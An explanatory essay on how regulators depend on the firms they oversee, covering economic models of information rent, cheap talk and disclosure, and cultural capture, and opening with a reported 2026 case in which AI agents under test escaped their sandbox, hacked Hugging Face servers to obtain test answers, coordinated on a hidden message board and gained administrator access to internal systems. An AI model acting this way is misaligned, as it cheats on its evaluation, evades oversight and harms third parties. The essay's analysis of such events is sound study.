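# Information asymmetry and cognitive capture between technology regulators and industry

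## How regulators come to depend on the firms they regulate

Governments regulate aircraft, banks, nuclear plants and, lately, artificial intelligence, and in each case many of the people who know the product best work for the company that makes it. The regulator reads test results that the company produced about its own design. Economists call this information asymmetry, meaning that the regulated firm knows things relevant to regulation that the regulator does not. Almost everyone agrees that it exists, but there is disagreement about how it affects a regulator's judgement, and in particular about whether officials who learn about an industry mainly from that industry come to judge it as the industry would, even when nobody has bribed them or promised them a job.

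### The Hugging Face incident

An incident in July 2026 illustrates this dependence. OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, was testing how well its models could break into computer systems, inside an environment built to keep them off the open internet. The models escaped and broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, in search of the test answers. Hugging Face detected the intrusion and announced it on 16 July. According to NPR's *OpenAI blamed a hacking event on its AI models gone rogue*, Hugging Face suspected an AI agent (a model that acts by itself over many steps) but learned more only the following week. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), OpenAI's monitoring raised an alert on 19 July, three days after Hugging Face's announcement. Staff made the connection to the break-in on 20 July, and OpenAI disclosed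 its part on 21 July.

Brando Benifei, an Italian politician who helped steer the EU's AI Act through the European Parliament, complained that the EU had learned of the affair from a company blog post and demanded that the EU's AI regulator use its powers more actively, according to *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (高, 2026), a report for the Chinese business outlet Yicai.

The complaint is partly fair. OpenAI (2026) disclosed the break-in publicly in a blog post that gave preliminary findings and promised a technical report. The German broadcaster DW based its news story on that post and on a statement by OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman. So journalists, and most members of parliament, did learn of the break-in as Benifei described. But the European Commission, the EU's executive, had some warning. OpenAI's rival Anthropic had just admitted to similar break-ins by its own models, and Foo, in *EU in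 talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks*, quotes a Commission official who said that both companies had informed the Commission "bilaterally before they become public". OpenAI cannot have given much warning, since it connected its models to the break-in only a day before it published the post.

A narrower version of Benifei's complaint still holds, and it matters more than the original. Officials got their facts from the company, whether they read a blog post or took a phone call.

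### Data, explanation and framing

Regulators depend on firms most plainly for data, because only the firm can establish what happened. Hugging Face could study the traces on its own servers, but OpenAI held the records of what the agents had done before they arrived. On 24 July, Fortune's *AI executives demand OpenAI release more details* (2026) noted that neither company had yet given the exact date of the attack. OpenAI's dated timeline came out on 26 August with information no outsider could have found. In late May, a team inside the company had already seen an agent using an improvised message board and reaching the internet against the rules. The leaders who handled a related security incident in early July did not grasp the significance of what the team had seen.

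A legal duty to report incidents reduces this dependence, but regulators still rely on the firm to recognise an incident and report it. In the separate RubyGems case, a Commission spokesperson confirmed that the regulator knew of the incident and was in contact with OpenAI, but that OpenAI had filed no formal report (Euractiv, *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité*). The AI Act requires developers to report "serious incidents" without undue delay but leaves some doubt about how serious an incident has to be.

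A regulator can have every date right and still depend on the firm to explain why an incident happened. In July OpenAI wrote that its models had been "hyperfocused" on solving the test. By late August it had a much fuller account, which said that training had reinforced the habit of cheating on hard tasks, that the agents rarely gave up on tasks that looked impossible, and that they picked up goals from one another. Part of the evidence is that no OpenAI model had ever solved 198 of the test's 898 tasks, and 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on their message board came from those 198. The explanation is plausible and may well be right, but checking it requires the training records and the agents' written reasoning, and OpenAI holds both.

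According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), OpenAI let three outside reviewers work on its premises for a total of six days. Two were from METR, which evaluates AI models, and one was from Redwood Research, which studies how to keep AI systems under control. They report that OpenAI made no redactions important to their conclusions beyond those they disclose. This was a real check, and regulators in older industries have sometimes had less, but the company set its terms. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI asked the reviewers to look only at events between 7 and 13 July. That window excludes the sightings in late May and most of the week in which the agents turned against OpenAI's internal network and gained administrator access to a research cluster.

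The subtlest way regulators depend on firms is for framing, or deciding what sort of problem an incident is. In its July post, OpenAI called the break-in an "unprecedented cyber incident", and much of the post is about security, specifically patching the flaws and giving defenders capable models. DW and NPR both repeated the phrase. Five weeks later OpenAI described the same events as a case of misalignment, meaning that the models had acted against the goals of their assigned tasks, and as a "warning shot" for the world. Joshua Saxe, a security entrepreneur who used to work at Meta, told Scientific American that the testing itself was "totally normal" but that the incident would nonetheless look like an inflection point in AI safety. The Alabama Attorney General's Office (2026) framed the incident as negligence, subpoenaing OpenAI over a "complete lack of oversight and adequate safeguards".

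Each of these labels calls for a different response: better patching for a cyber incident, changes in how developers train models for misalignment, and a penalty for negligence. In the EU, the label may also decide whether the law applies. *The OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident* (Küsters) argues that the break-in probably escapes the AI Act's reporting duty because the Act exempts testing done before a model reaches the market. *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* (Herbosch and Bastians, 2026) argues the opposite. OpenAI first described one of the models involved as "pre-release", then specified a week later that it was an internal research prototype it had never intended to release. There is no particular reason to doubt the correction, but if the exemption depends on what a company meant to do with a model, the company is the best source on that too.

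None of this gave OpenAI control of the story, as the Alabama subpoena shows. In September, Benifei urged the regulator to obtain access to the models and run its own evaluations "rather than rely on corporate self-reporting" (quoted in Euronews, *Rogue OpenAI agents hijacked a German wiki*, 2026).

### From dependence to capture

A regulator's dependence on the firms it regulates may or may not lead to regulatory capture. In *Preventing Regulatory Capture* (2014), the political scientist Daniel Carpenter and the historian David Moss define capture as the repeated steering of regulation away from the public interest and toward the regulated industry, by the industry's own intent and action. Under this definition, a single bad decision is not capture, and neither is an honest mistake that happens to suit a firm. They also set a three-part test for anyone who alleges capture.

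In the best-known theory of capture, set out in *The Theory of Economic Regulation* (1971), the University of Chicago economist George Stigler argued that industries as a rule acquire their regulation and have it run mainly for their own benefit. This theory has little to do with what regulators know. The state can offer firms favours they cannot get on the market, such as paying subsidies, keeping newcomers out, holding back substitute products and fixing prices. Each firm in a small industry gains a great deal from these favours, so the firms organise to get them. The cost is spread across millions of consumers, who each lose too little to have a good reason to find out about it. The industry can also supply the votes and money that politicians need. Stigler tested the idea on the weight limits that American states set for trucks in the early 1930s. The limits were looser where farmers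 owned more trucks, where railway hauls were long enough that trucks competed with them less, and where the roads were better. The first two patterns are consistent with limits that followed the strength of the interests on each side, but the third fits a regulator who simply cared about road damage.

In material capture, the kind Stigler described, regulators knowingly serve the industry out of self-interest, in return for money, future jobs or political support. In cognitive capture, they adopt the industry's perceptions and aims as their own, without bribe or threat. The idea of cognitive capture is much older than the name. In 1892 Richard Olney, a corporate lawyer who soon became US attorney general, advised a railway president not to seek the repeal of the law that had created the Interstate Commerce Commission, the federal railway regulator. Olney wrote that the older such a commission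 gets, the more inclined it will be to take the "business and railroad view of things". Carpenter and Moss quote the letter but warn that it records a prediction by an observer with a stake in the matter, and is not evidence that the commission went on to behave that way.

Material and cognitive capture call for different remedies. Gift bans and waiting periods before officials may join regulated firms work against material capture, but an official who sincerely shares the industry's views can comply with all such rules. Cognitive capture is also much harder to detect. Payments and job moves leave records, but an official who has absorbed a firm's outlook looks much like one who was persuaded by a good argument, and the industry's arguments are sometimes good.

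### Why dependence need not be improper

By OpenAI's account, a rule requiring developers to test dangerous models only in environments with no direct internet access would not have prevented the July incident, because the company already met that standard. The models escaped through an internal service for installing software, using a flaw that the service's maker did not know about. To write a better rule, a regulator would need to know how developers build these environments and where they tend to fail. Most of the people who know this work for the developers, so a regulator that stayed independent by refusing to talk to them would write bad rules.

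In the year before it could impose penalties, the AI Office, the European Commission body that enforces the AI Act's rules for general-purpose AI models, received information from developers and held technical discussions with them about how they assess and reduce severe risks, according to the Commission's guidance on the Act. Agence Europe's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office work on AI safety* reports a parliamentary answer that put the office at more than 140 people, with over 40 in the safety unit, most of them with technical backgrounds. Stan (2026), in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*, gives a slightly lower figure for the unit that evaluates models.

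People who worry about "ignorant regulators" tend to conflate expertise with access to information. Even excellent security engineers could not have dated the attack without the logs. Hiring fixes a lack of expertise but does much less to provide access, which requires either the firm's cooperation or a legal power to compel it.

### The regulators and laws in AI

The AI Office has had such powers since 2 August 2026. It can demand documents, evaluate models, request access to them and, as Stan reports, fine a developer up to 3% of worldwide turnover. Shortly before that date the EU postponed other parts of the AI Act, chiefly the requirements for high-risk uses of AI, but WSGR Data Advisor's *EU AI Act enforcement phase begins* (2026) confirms that the delay does not affect these powers. For models that were on the market before August 2025, developers generally have until August 2027 to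 comply. Stanciuc's *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (2026) reports that the office sent both companies formal requests for information in October and was still assessing the replies in early December.

In the United States, the most specific rules come from the states. California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, applies to large developers of frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. Each developer must report critical safety incidents to the state and publish a safety framework that names the severe risks it tests for, the levels that trigger action and the safeguards it will then apply. New York's RAISE Act, signed in December 2025, imposes similar duties from 1 January 2027. At the federal level, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) has a general power to act against unfair or deceptive business practices and can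 compel companies to hand over documents and testimony.

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation, in the US Department of Commerce, and the UK's AI Security Institute are government bodies that test models but are not regulators. Both began testing under voluntary agreements with developers. Their results are still influential. For example, OpenAI's first post on the July incident cited the UK institute's finding that models such as GPT-5.6 Sol, which was involved in the incident, can increasingly sustain long and complex cyber operations.

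### Four views of the problem

Scholars disagree about what is wrong with this dependence. Economists in the tradition of Jean-Jacques Laffont and Jean Tirole treat private information as an advantage that a firm will exploit and that well-designed rules can limit, though with trade-offs. The legal scholar James Kwak argues that regulators come to think like the industry through shared identity, status and social relationships, a process he calls cultural capture. Wendy Wagner, also a legal scholar, emphasises that a firm can gain control by supplying material too voluminous and complex for the regulator or its critics to process. Sceptics such as Carpenter and Moss reply that influence should not be called capture without proof, and that people allege capture far more often than they prove it.

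Evidence could inform the disagreements between these views. If Wagner is right, a power to demand more documents could leave a regulator worse off, whereas the economists think more information is nearly always a gain. Kwak expects closeness to a firm to shift an official's decisions even when no money is at stake. The sceptics want to see those decisions and to know whether the official was simply right to agree with the firm. Frontier AI developers do not fully understand their own models, and it is unclear whether this deepens the regulator's dependence on them or leaves both sides equally uncertain. The answers affect what lawmakers should do when a firm says a rule is technically impossible, whether they should model the law on developers' own safety frameworks, how far they can rely on compulsory powers to obtain the facts, and which checks would keep a regulator's judgement independent.

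## The economists' view: private information is an advantage that rules can limit

Economists in the tradition of Laffont and Tirole start from a firm that knows its own costs and can overstate them to its regulator. The firm reports whatever is most profitable, and the regulator expects this and writes rules that account for it. The public still gets less than it would if the regulator had the same information as the firm, even when nobody is corrupt or gullible. If this account is right, some decisions that look like distorted judgement are the best an official could make with limited information.

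### Principal and agent

Economists treat regulation as a relationship between a principal, who wants something done, and an agent, who does it and knows more about it. The regulator is the principal and the firm is the agent. The firm has hidden information, such as its costs or the dangers of its product, and economists call this information the firm's type. The firm also takes hidden actions, because the regulator cannot observe how hard it works to reduce those costs or dangers.

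Mechanism design is the branch of economics that looks for rules that produce good outcomes when each agent has private information, called its type. *Incentive Aware AI Regulations* (2026) applies it to AI, with the regulator as the designer of the rules and the companies that provide models as the agents. The field relies on the revelation principle, a theorem from the 1970s. Under this principle, whatever a regulator can achieve through an elaborate procedure, it can also achieve by asking the firm for its type, as long as the consequences of each answer make honesty the firm's best choice. The regulator then has to work out what it must give up to make honesty the best choice.

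In *Regulating a Monopolist with Unknown Costs* (1982), Baron and Myerson solved that problem for a monopoly. In their model, the regulator asks the firm for its costs, then sets the price and a subsidy based on the answer. The rules must ensure that the firm doesn't lose money and has no incentive to misreport its costs.

### A worked example

Suppose a regulator pays a firm to install a safeguard. A safeguard at level q is worth 10q − q²/2 to the public, so one more unit is worth about 10 − q, slightly less than the unit before it. The firm's cost is either 1 or 2 per unit, with equal odds. The regulator wants to maximize the public value minus what it pays.

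A regulator who knows the firm's cost adds units until one more is worth only what it costs. With a low-cost firm, that means 10 − q = 1, so q is 9. The safeguard is worth 49.5, the regulator pays 9, and the public gains 40.5. With a high-cost firm, q is 8, the safeguard is worth 48, the regulator pays 16, and the public gains 32. The average of the two gains is 36.25.

Now suppose only the firm knows its cost. If the regulator makes the same two offers (9 units for a payment of 9, or 8 units for 16), the low-cost firm will claim to be high-cost. It does 8 units of work at a cost of 8, collects 16 and makes a profit of 8. The regulator ends up with 32 whichever firm it faces.

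To stop this, the regulator has to pay the low-cost firm as much for honesty as it could make by lying. Lying earns the firm 1 for every unit in the high-cost offer, because its cost per unit is 1 lower than the high-cost firm's. If the high-cost offer stays at 8 units, the regulator must pay 8 for honesty. This payment is the information rent, the gain a firm keeps because the regulator cannot see its true costs or abilities.

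The regulator can do slightly better by requiring less safeguard from the high-cost firm. At 8 units, the last bit of safeguard is worth only what it costs, so the public loses almost nothing by giving it up, while the rent falls by 1 for each unit cut. The public loses more with each further cut. If the firm is equally likely to be either type, the regulator should stop at q = 7, where the net value of the last unit, 10 − q − 2, equals the 1 saved in rent by cutting it.

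The best menu is therefore 9 units for 16, or 7 units for 14. The low-cost firm makes 7 on either offer, so it gains nothing by lying, and economists assume by convention that it then tells the truth. The high-cost firm breaks even on the 7-unit offer and would lose 2 on the 9-unit offer. The public gains 49.5 − 16 = 33.5 from a low-cost firm and 45.5 − 14 = 31.5 from a high-cost one, an average of 32.5.

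| What the regulator does | Safeguard from low-cost firm | Safeguard from high-cost firm | Rent of low-cost firm | Expected public value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knows the cost | 9 | 8 | 0 | 36.25 |
| Believes whatever the firm reports | 8 | 8 | 8 | 32 |
| Pays for honesty but leaves the safeguard alone | 9 | 8 | 8 | 32.25 |
| Offers the best menu | 9 | 7 | 7 | 32.5 |

Even with the best possible rules, the public loses 3.75 because the regulator does not know the firm's cost. Of this, 3.5 is rent that goes to the firm's owners, and 0.25 is value that nobody gets. How serious the loss is depends on how much the regulator cares who has the money. Armstrong and Sappington (2005), in *Recent Developments in the Theory of Regulation*, give the general formula. The regulator should treat the high-cost firm's cost as higher than it is by φ/(1 − φ) × (1 − α) × Δc, where φ is the chance that the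 firm is low-cost, α is the weight the regulator puts on a dollar of profit compared with a dollar for the public, and Δc is the gap between the two costs. In the example this comes to 1, so the regulator treats a cost of 2 as a cost of 3 and buys 7 units. A regulator who valued profit as highly as public benefit (α = 1) would not weaken the safeguard.

The menu recovers only 0.5 of the 4.25 that a regulator loses by believing the firm. The proportion would change with different numbers, but some rent remains whenever the regulator wants both types of firm to take part and can rely only on the firm's report.

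The example also shows that outsiders can mistake an honest regulator's decisions for capture. They would see it pay 16 for work that cost 9, and accept a weaker safeguard from a firm that said its costs were high. Both decisions are the best the regulator can do with the information it has, even though they look like favouritism.

### Shrinking the firm's advantage

In Baron and Myerson's model, the regulator never sees what the firm spends. Real regulators can often inspect the accounts, so Laffont and Tirole's 1986 model assumes that the regulator sees the final cost but cannot tell whether a high figure reflects a hard job or a lack of effort. If the regulator pays a fixed price, the firm has every reason to economise, but a firm with an easy job makes a large profit. Reimbursing whatever the firm spends removes that profit, but it also removes the reason to economise.

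Laffont and Tirole propose offering firms a menu of contracts. One contract is close to a fixed price, and a firm with an easy job chooses it because it expects its costs to be lower than the price. Another reimburses much of any overrun, which suits a firm with a hard job. Laffont and Tirole (1988) recall that the best way to share overruns was linear, with the firm bearing a fixed fraction of each extra dollar. The regulator is still worse off for its ignorance, because a firm with a hard job makes too little effort to cut its costs. Stronger incentives for that firm would raise the rent of a firm with an easy job.

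Their 1988 paper extends the model to repeated dealings, where honesty costs a firm more. If a low-cost firm reveals its type this year, the regulator can offer it 9 units for 9 next year, with no rent. Firms that foresee this have a reason to hide their abilities from the start. An AI developer that shows it can meet a strict safeguard at low cost may reasonably expect the safeguard to become a requirement.

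Sometimes the firm's incentives to exaggerate offset each other, which benefits the regulator. Suppose that the low-cost firm in the example can reach its low unit cost only by spending an extra 8.5 on equipment, and that the regulator knows this relationship but not which firm it faces. The regulator offers to pay 17.5 for 9 units or 16 for 8 units. A low-cost firm that claimed high unit costs would receive 16 for work that cost it 16.5. A high-cost firm that claimed low unit costs would receive 17.5 for work that cost it 18. Both firms therefore report truthfully, and neither earns any rent. Armstrong and Sappington suggest that regulators might deliberately create such situations, for instance by requiring technologies whose fixed costs are high when their running costs are low.

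A regulator can also check a firm's claims about its costs. In Baron and Besanko (1984), *Regulation, Asymmetric Information, and Auditing*, the regulator audits a firm that reports high costs and orders a refund if the costs turn out lower than the report implied. A legal power to compel data also directly addresses the regulator's lack of information. Even an inaccurate audit can deter false claims if the penalties are large enough. In the worked example, if an audit identifies the true cost only 60% of the time, the regulator can ask any firm that claims high costs for 8 units, pay it 32 if the audit agrees, and fine it 8 if the audit disagrees. An honest high-cost firm then receives 16 on average, which covers its costs. A low-cost firm that lies receives 8 on average, which only covers its own costs, so it gains nothing by lying and the public gets its 36.25 back. However, the honest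 firm has a 40% chance of spending 16 on a safeguard and then paying a fine. Armstrong and Sappington point out that this scheme stops working when the law limits penalties or when firms cannot bear that much risk.

### When the agency can hide what it learns

So far the regulator has been a single person acting in the public interest. *The Politics of Government Decision-Making*, a 1988 working paper by Laffont and Tirole published in 1991, divides the regulator into a legislature and an agency. The legislature wants what is good for the public but has no time to study the industry, so it relies on the agency, which sometimes finds proof of the firm's true type. The agency cannot forge proof, but it can hide what it has found and report that it found nothing.

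The firm will reward officials for that silence, though seldom with cash. Laffont and Tirole list future jobs, personal friendships and a firm's willingness not to criticise the agency in public. They assume that it costs the firm more than a dollar to give officials a favour they value at a dollar. The legislature can counter these favours by rewarding the agency for evidence, but the reward has to match what the firm would offer, which could be as much as the full rent it stands to lose. The legislature therefore changes the rules to shrink that rent, so that a smaller reward is enough.

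In the worked example, suppose that when the firm is low-cost the agency finds proof half the time, and that it costs the firm 2 to do officials a favour worth 1 to them. With an incorruptible agency, the best menu requires 7.5 units from a high-cost firm, and expected public value is 34.31. With a corruptible agency, the legislature has to offer a reward of half the firm's rent, and it does best to cut the high-cost safeguard to 7.25 units. The reward is then about 3.6, and public value falls to 33.39, which is still better than the 32.5 the legislature could get with no agency.

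The firm loses too. When the agency finds nothing, a low-cost firm keeps a rent of 7.25 instead of 7.5, because the legislature has adjusted the rules to guard against bribery. Laffont and Tirole conclude that an interest group's own power can hurt it.

They also found that a lobby's power depends on what it wants. The agency in their model can help a group only by hiding information from the legislature, so only groups that gain from the legislature's ignorance have any influence. When pollution rises with output, environmentalists gain because a legislature that knows less about the firm orders less output. The firm also benefits from concealment, so the two groups' pressures on the agency add up. When the firm's job is to install equipment that reduces pollution, the legislature's ignorance leads to less equipment, so environmentalists want the information revealed and have no influence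 over the agency.

Laffont and Tirole offer a theory of material capture, in which an official knows the truth and conceals it for gain. The remedies (rewards for evidence, smaller stakes and, in related work, paying rival advocates to investigate) all change how much the official gains by concealing the truth. These remedies would do little about an official who had found the evidence but believed the firm's explanation and saw nothing to report.

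### What talk alone can convey

Much of what firms tell regulators is backed by neither money nor proof. A company may tell officials that a model is fairly safe, for example, and the officials must decide how much to believe it. Crawford and Sobel (1982), in *Strategic Information Transmission*, analysed this situation, which economists now call cheap talk. In their model, a better-informed sender gives a message to a receiver, who then takes an action that affects them both. Lying itself carries no penalty for the sender, but the receiver knows what the sender wants.

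In a simple model, a rule's leniency runs from 0 (very strict) to 1 (very lenient). The facts justify one point on this scale. Every point is equally likely, and only the firm knows the right one. The regulator wants to set the rule exactly at that point, while the firm wants it 0.1 higher. Each side's loss is the square of the distance between the rule and the point that side wants.

The firm cannot credibly give the exact number. If the regulator believed whatever number it gave, a firm whose facts justified 0.5 would say 0.6. If the regulator subtracted 0.1 from everything, the firm would add 0.2. The firm can credibly make only a vague statement. In this case it can send at most two messages, which amount to "below 0.3" and "above 0.3". The regulator responds to each with the middle of its range, 0.15 or 0.65. A firm whose facts justify exactly 0.3 would like 0.4, which is equally far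 from both responses, so it has no preference between the messages. Firms below 0.3 prefer the stricter response and firms above it prefer the more lenient one, so neither has a reason to lie.

The firm could send three credible messages only if its bias were below 1/12, or about 0.083. If the bias is 0.25 or more, a sensible regulator should believe nothing the firm says. Of the two messages, "be strict with us" narrows the truth to less than a third of the scale, while "be lenient" leaves 70% of it open, so officials are right to learn more from a firm's admissions than from its reassurances.

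Even this crude exchange helps the regulator, reducing its expected squared error from 0.083 if it ignores the firm to 0.031 if it listens to the two messages. It would do better still by letting the firm choose the rule, because the error would then never exceed 0.1 and the squared error would never exceed 0.01. Letting the firm choose remains better than acting on its messages until the bias reaches about 0.29, at which point the regulator would do equally well by ignoring the firm and picking the middle of the scale. So a regulator that routinely adopts an industry's recommendations may be acting rationally. But it needs to be right about the size of the bias, which it cannot learn from the firm.

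### Why silence should give a firm away

Firms can often prove what they say, for instance by publishing test results. Kartik, in *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs*, contrasts cheap talk with the models of verifiable disclosure that Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom introduced in 1981. In those models a firm may withhold information but cannot lie about it. That restriction alone should lead firms to disclose everything voluntarily.

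Suppose that developers test their models and get safety grades from 1 to 5, all equally common. If nobody publishes, the regulator assumes that a silent developer has the average grade of 3. Developers with a 4 or 5 gain by publishing, so they do. The silent ones now average 2, so developers with a 3 publish too. That lowers the average to 1.5, and those with a 2 publish as well. Only the 1s stay silent, and the regulator can infer their grade from that, so it learns every grade without requiring disclosure.

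Companies keep plenty of secrets, so some part of this argument must fail in practice. In 1985 the accounting scholar Ronald Dye identified a likely reason, which is that the argument holds only if the regulator knows that the firm has the information. If some firms never ran the test and cannot prove it, a firm with a bad result can pass for one of them.

The share of tested firms that can hide a bad result depends on how many firms have run the test. The regulator rates each silent firm at the average for all silent firms, including those that have no result to publish. A tested firm publishes only if its result beats that rating. If results are spread evenly from 0 to 1 and half of all firms have run the test, the rating settles at 0.41, so the worst 41% of tested firms stay silent and the regulator overrates them. If 90% of firms have run the test, the worst 24% of tested firms can still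 hide their results.

This gap matters a good deal for AI, where companies can plausibly claim ignorance about their own systems. Outsiders cannot easily distinguish a company that did not understand what it saw, as OpenAI says happened with its team's sighting in late May, from one that chose not to disclose it. A duty to disclose only what a firm knows could make matters worse by giving the firm a reason not to look. A duty to run the test avoids this problem because the firm can no longer explain its silence by claiming ignorance.

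### Applying the models to AI developers

Several economists and computer scientists have recently tried to design rules for AI along these lines. Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles (2026), in *Regulating Artificial Intelligence*, treat the developer's beliefs about risk as the hidden information. In their model, the developer is more optimistic about the dangers than the rest of society, and can release an algorithm to everyone or try it first on a limited group of users.

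Guerreiro and colleagues show why the textbook remedy for harm to third parties, a tax equal to the harm, fails here. Suppose a model would earn its developer 50. The regulator sees a 10% chance that it will do 1,000 of damage, and the developer sees a 1% chance. The regulator expects damage of 100, so it would block the release. A developer that has to pay for actual damage expects to pay 10, so it would release the model. The regulator could instead charge a tax in advance and set it higher for more optimistic developers, but developers would then pretend to be pessimistic.

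Their solution is to regulate the release itself. The regulator either allows it or requires a trial with a limited number of users. After the trial, the regulator decides whether the developer may release the algorithm widely or must withdraw it. This works even if nobody else knows what the developer believes. But the regulator must be able to reverse its decision, so the solution doesn't work for cases such as published model weights, which anyone may have copied.

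Guerreiro and colleagues' policy also needs a regulator that judges the risk independently. They measure welfare by the regulator's beliefs and treat the two sides' opinions as fixed, so neither persuades the other. If the developer's optimism rests on real knowledge, the policy will hold back good products. If the regulator has taken its estimate from the developer, the policy will have much less effect. A regulator who, like the developer, saw a 1% chance of damage would expect a harm of 10 against a gain of 50 and approve the release without a trial.

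Bornstein, Che and colleagues (2024), in *Auction-Based Regulation for Artificial Intelligence*, propose a contest in which developers submit models for approval. The regulator rejects any model that falls below a threshold and gives an extra reward to developers that comply better than their peers. The contest is an all-pay auction, in which a developer's bid is in effect what it spends on compliance and losers do not get their bids back. In their experiments, this raised compliance by 20% and participation by 15% compared with simpler schemes. But the regulator must measure compliance well enough to rank the developers, which is a large part of the difficulty in regulating AI models.

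The Harvard economist Roland Fryer brought the argument to a wider public in the Wall Street Journal in March 2026, describing asymmetric information as the basic challenge of regulation. *WSJ Opinion*, a summary of the article, illustrates the approach with a menu for AI companies. A company can give a certified auditor full access in return for lighter rules, or keep its secrets and accept strict liability, with penalties that match the harm it does to society. Safe companies should choose the audit, which is a small burden for them, and risky ones should choose liability, so each company's choice reveals whether it is safe or risky.

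The summary includes the caveat that some companies, such as start-ups still learning about their own systems, do not know their type. Guerreiro and colleagues' result suggests a more awkward problem, which is that a dangerous company that sincerely believes it is safe would be happy with strict liability because it never expects to pay damages.

### What the regulator has to know already

In the worked example, the regulator had a budget, but AI regulators do not usually pay developers to install safeguards. Amador and Bagwell (2022), in *Regulating a monopolist with uncertain costs without transfers*, removed the payments from Baron and Myerson's problem and found conditions under which the best policy is a price cap. The nearest equivalent for a safeguard would be one minimum standard for every firm, which may be sensible but does not lead firms to reveal their private information.

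A deeper limit of these models is how much they assume the regulator knows. The regulator does not know which type of firm it faces, but it knows what types there are and how likely each one is, and it reasons from that knowledge without bias. Armstrong and Sappington acknowledge that they presume a regulator who is "well informed about the structure of the regulatory environment". In practice, the industry is often the most convenient source of that knowledge.

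Suppose that years of contact with the industry have convinced the regulator in the worked example that the safeguard costs 2 or 3 per unit, when it actually costs 1 or 2. The regulator follows the economists' method correctly and offers 8 units for 22, or 6 units for 18. A firm with a true cost of 1 takes the 8 units and keeps 14. A firm with a true cost of 2 makes 6 on either offer, and if it also takes the 8 units, the public gains 48 − 22 = 26 in every case. The mistaken list of types has cost the public 6.5 compared with the best menu, on top of the 3.75 already lost because the regulator did not know which cost the firm had. The regulator might eventually wonder why no firm takes the offer meant for high-cost firms, but the method does not require it to check its list of types.

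## The cultural view: regulators come to think like the industry

The economists' models do not explain how a regulator comes to have a mistaken picture of an industry, or why nobody in the agency questions it. The cultural view's explanation is that officials sincerely adopt an industry's outlook, partly because of how they feel about the people in it. The British economist John Kay thinks this honest kind of capture, which he calls intellectual capture, is the most common.

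### From Jackson Hole to deep capture

In August 2008, a year into the financial crisis, the economist Willem Buiter told a conference of central bankers at Jackson Hole, Wyoming, that Wall Street had captured the Federal Reserve, the US central bank, without bribing anyone. He pointed to the Fed's new emergency loans to securities dealers. The dealers offered assets as security, some of them hard to price, and banks acting for the dealers decided what those assets were worth. Buiter thought better designs were obviously available at the time. He also pointed to January 2008, when the Fed cut its interest rate by three-quarters of a percentage point after an unscheduled meeting. The only news he could find to explain the cut was a fall in share prices and fear in the financial sector.

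Buiter's explanation was that the Fed "listens to Wall Street and believes what it hears". He called this "cognitive regulatory capture" and thought it happened "as if by osmosis". He admitted that a central bank with no sympathy for Wall Street would also cut rates after a fall in share prices, because the fall can weaken the economy or predict a downturn. But he thought the Fed's cuts were bigger than those reasons could justify. Few people at the conference seemed to agree, according to a Wall Street Journal blog quoted in Tax Justice Network's *Fireworks at Jackson Hole* (2008).

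Buiter also compared the Fed, which supervised banks, with the European Central Bank (ECB), which at the time did not. He found the ECB much less responsive to the financial sector's pleading, and attributed this to its lack of a supervisory role. But the ECB regularly complained that it lacked information about individual banks, while the Fed was better informed. If Buiter is right, the contact that gives a regulator its knowledge also shifts its outlook. The two central banks differ in many other ways, though, so the comparison is only suggestive.

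Adair Turner, who chaired the UK's Financial Services Authority, used the phrase "cognitive capture" in a 2010 interview with staff of the US commission investigating the financial crisis. Kwak (2014), in *Cultural Capture and the Financial Crisis*, reports that Turner meant supervisors' tendency to work with a bank to solve problems instead of enforcing the existing rules.

Kwak had been working on the idea since 2009 with Simon Johnson, a former chief economist of the International Monetary Fund. In *The economy's favorite children*, Johnson (2009) wrote that American finance had gained political power by amassing "cultural capital", the sociologist Pierre Bourdieu's term for the tastes and knowledge by which elites recognise one another. In The Baseline Scenario's *Pierre Bourdieu, Tim Geithner, and Cultural Capital* (2009), Kwak applied the term to Timothy Geithner, who ran the Federal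 Reserve Bank of New York before he became Treasury secretary. The New York Times had reviewed two years of Geithner's calendar and found many meals with bankers, but no sign that he had traded favours for personal gain. Kwak thought the simplest explanation was that Geithner had come to see a few large banks as the pillar of the economy, and people who disagreed as unsophisticated.

A reader who had worked at the Fed replied that Geithner often used the opinions of Wall Street economists to challenge the Fed's own economists, and considered the staff's answers carefully. Challenging staff with outside opinions is good practice, unless nearly all of those opinions come from Wall Street.

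Hanson and Yosifon had already proposed a much broader theory, deep capture, in *The Situation* (2003). They argue that people overrate character and underrate circumstances when explaining behaviour. Powerful interests therefore have reason to shape the circumstances of influential people, including scientists and scholars, and even to shape what people mean by "the public interest". Their example is the Catholic astronomers of the seventeenth century, who sincerely believed that the Earth was at the centre of the universe because the Church had taught them so and most things around them seemed to confirm it. Hanson and Yosifon suggest that large corporations now shape beliefs as the Church did then.

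Hardly any evidence could count against the theory of deep capture. Hanson and Yosifon rightly say that an official's sincere belief is no evidence of freedom from capture, but they offer no clear way to recognise an official who is free. Kwak's theory is narrower and easier to examine, because it concerns contact between officials and the people they regulate. He argues that officials are more likely to adopt a position when it comes from someone they see as part of their own group, someone of higher status or someone they know socially.

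### Identity

People trust members of their own group more than they trust outsiders, and they like to act as they think a member should. Psychologists often test this by creating artificial groups. In one such experiment that Kwak cites, by Yan Chen and Sherry Xin Li, participants gave more money to members of their own group than to others, and were more likely to reward them and less likely to punish them. Another experiment used real groups, the platoons in a Swiss army training programme for officers. Trainees trusted members of their own platoon more than members of other platoons, and were more trustworthy towards them. The programme had assigned trainees to platoons at random, so similar backgrounds alone cannot explain the favouritism.

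Suppose a bank wants to use its own statistical model to calculate how much capital it must hold against losses, and sends a lawyer to ask the regulator for permission. The official reviewing the request went to the same law school as the lawyer, and several of his former colleagues now work for firms like hers. He does not intend to favour her, but when she tells him the model did well in the bank's own tests, he asks fewer questions than he would have asked a stranger.

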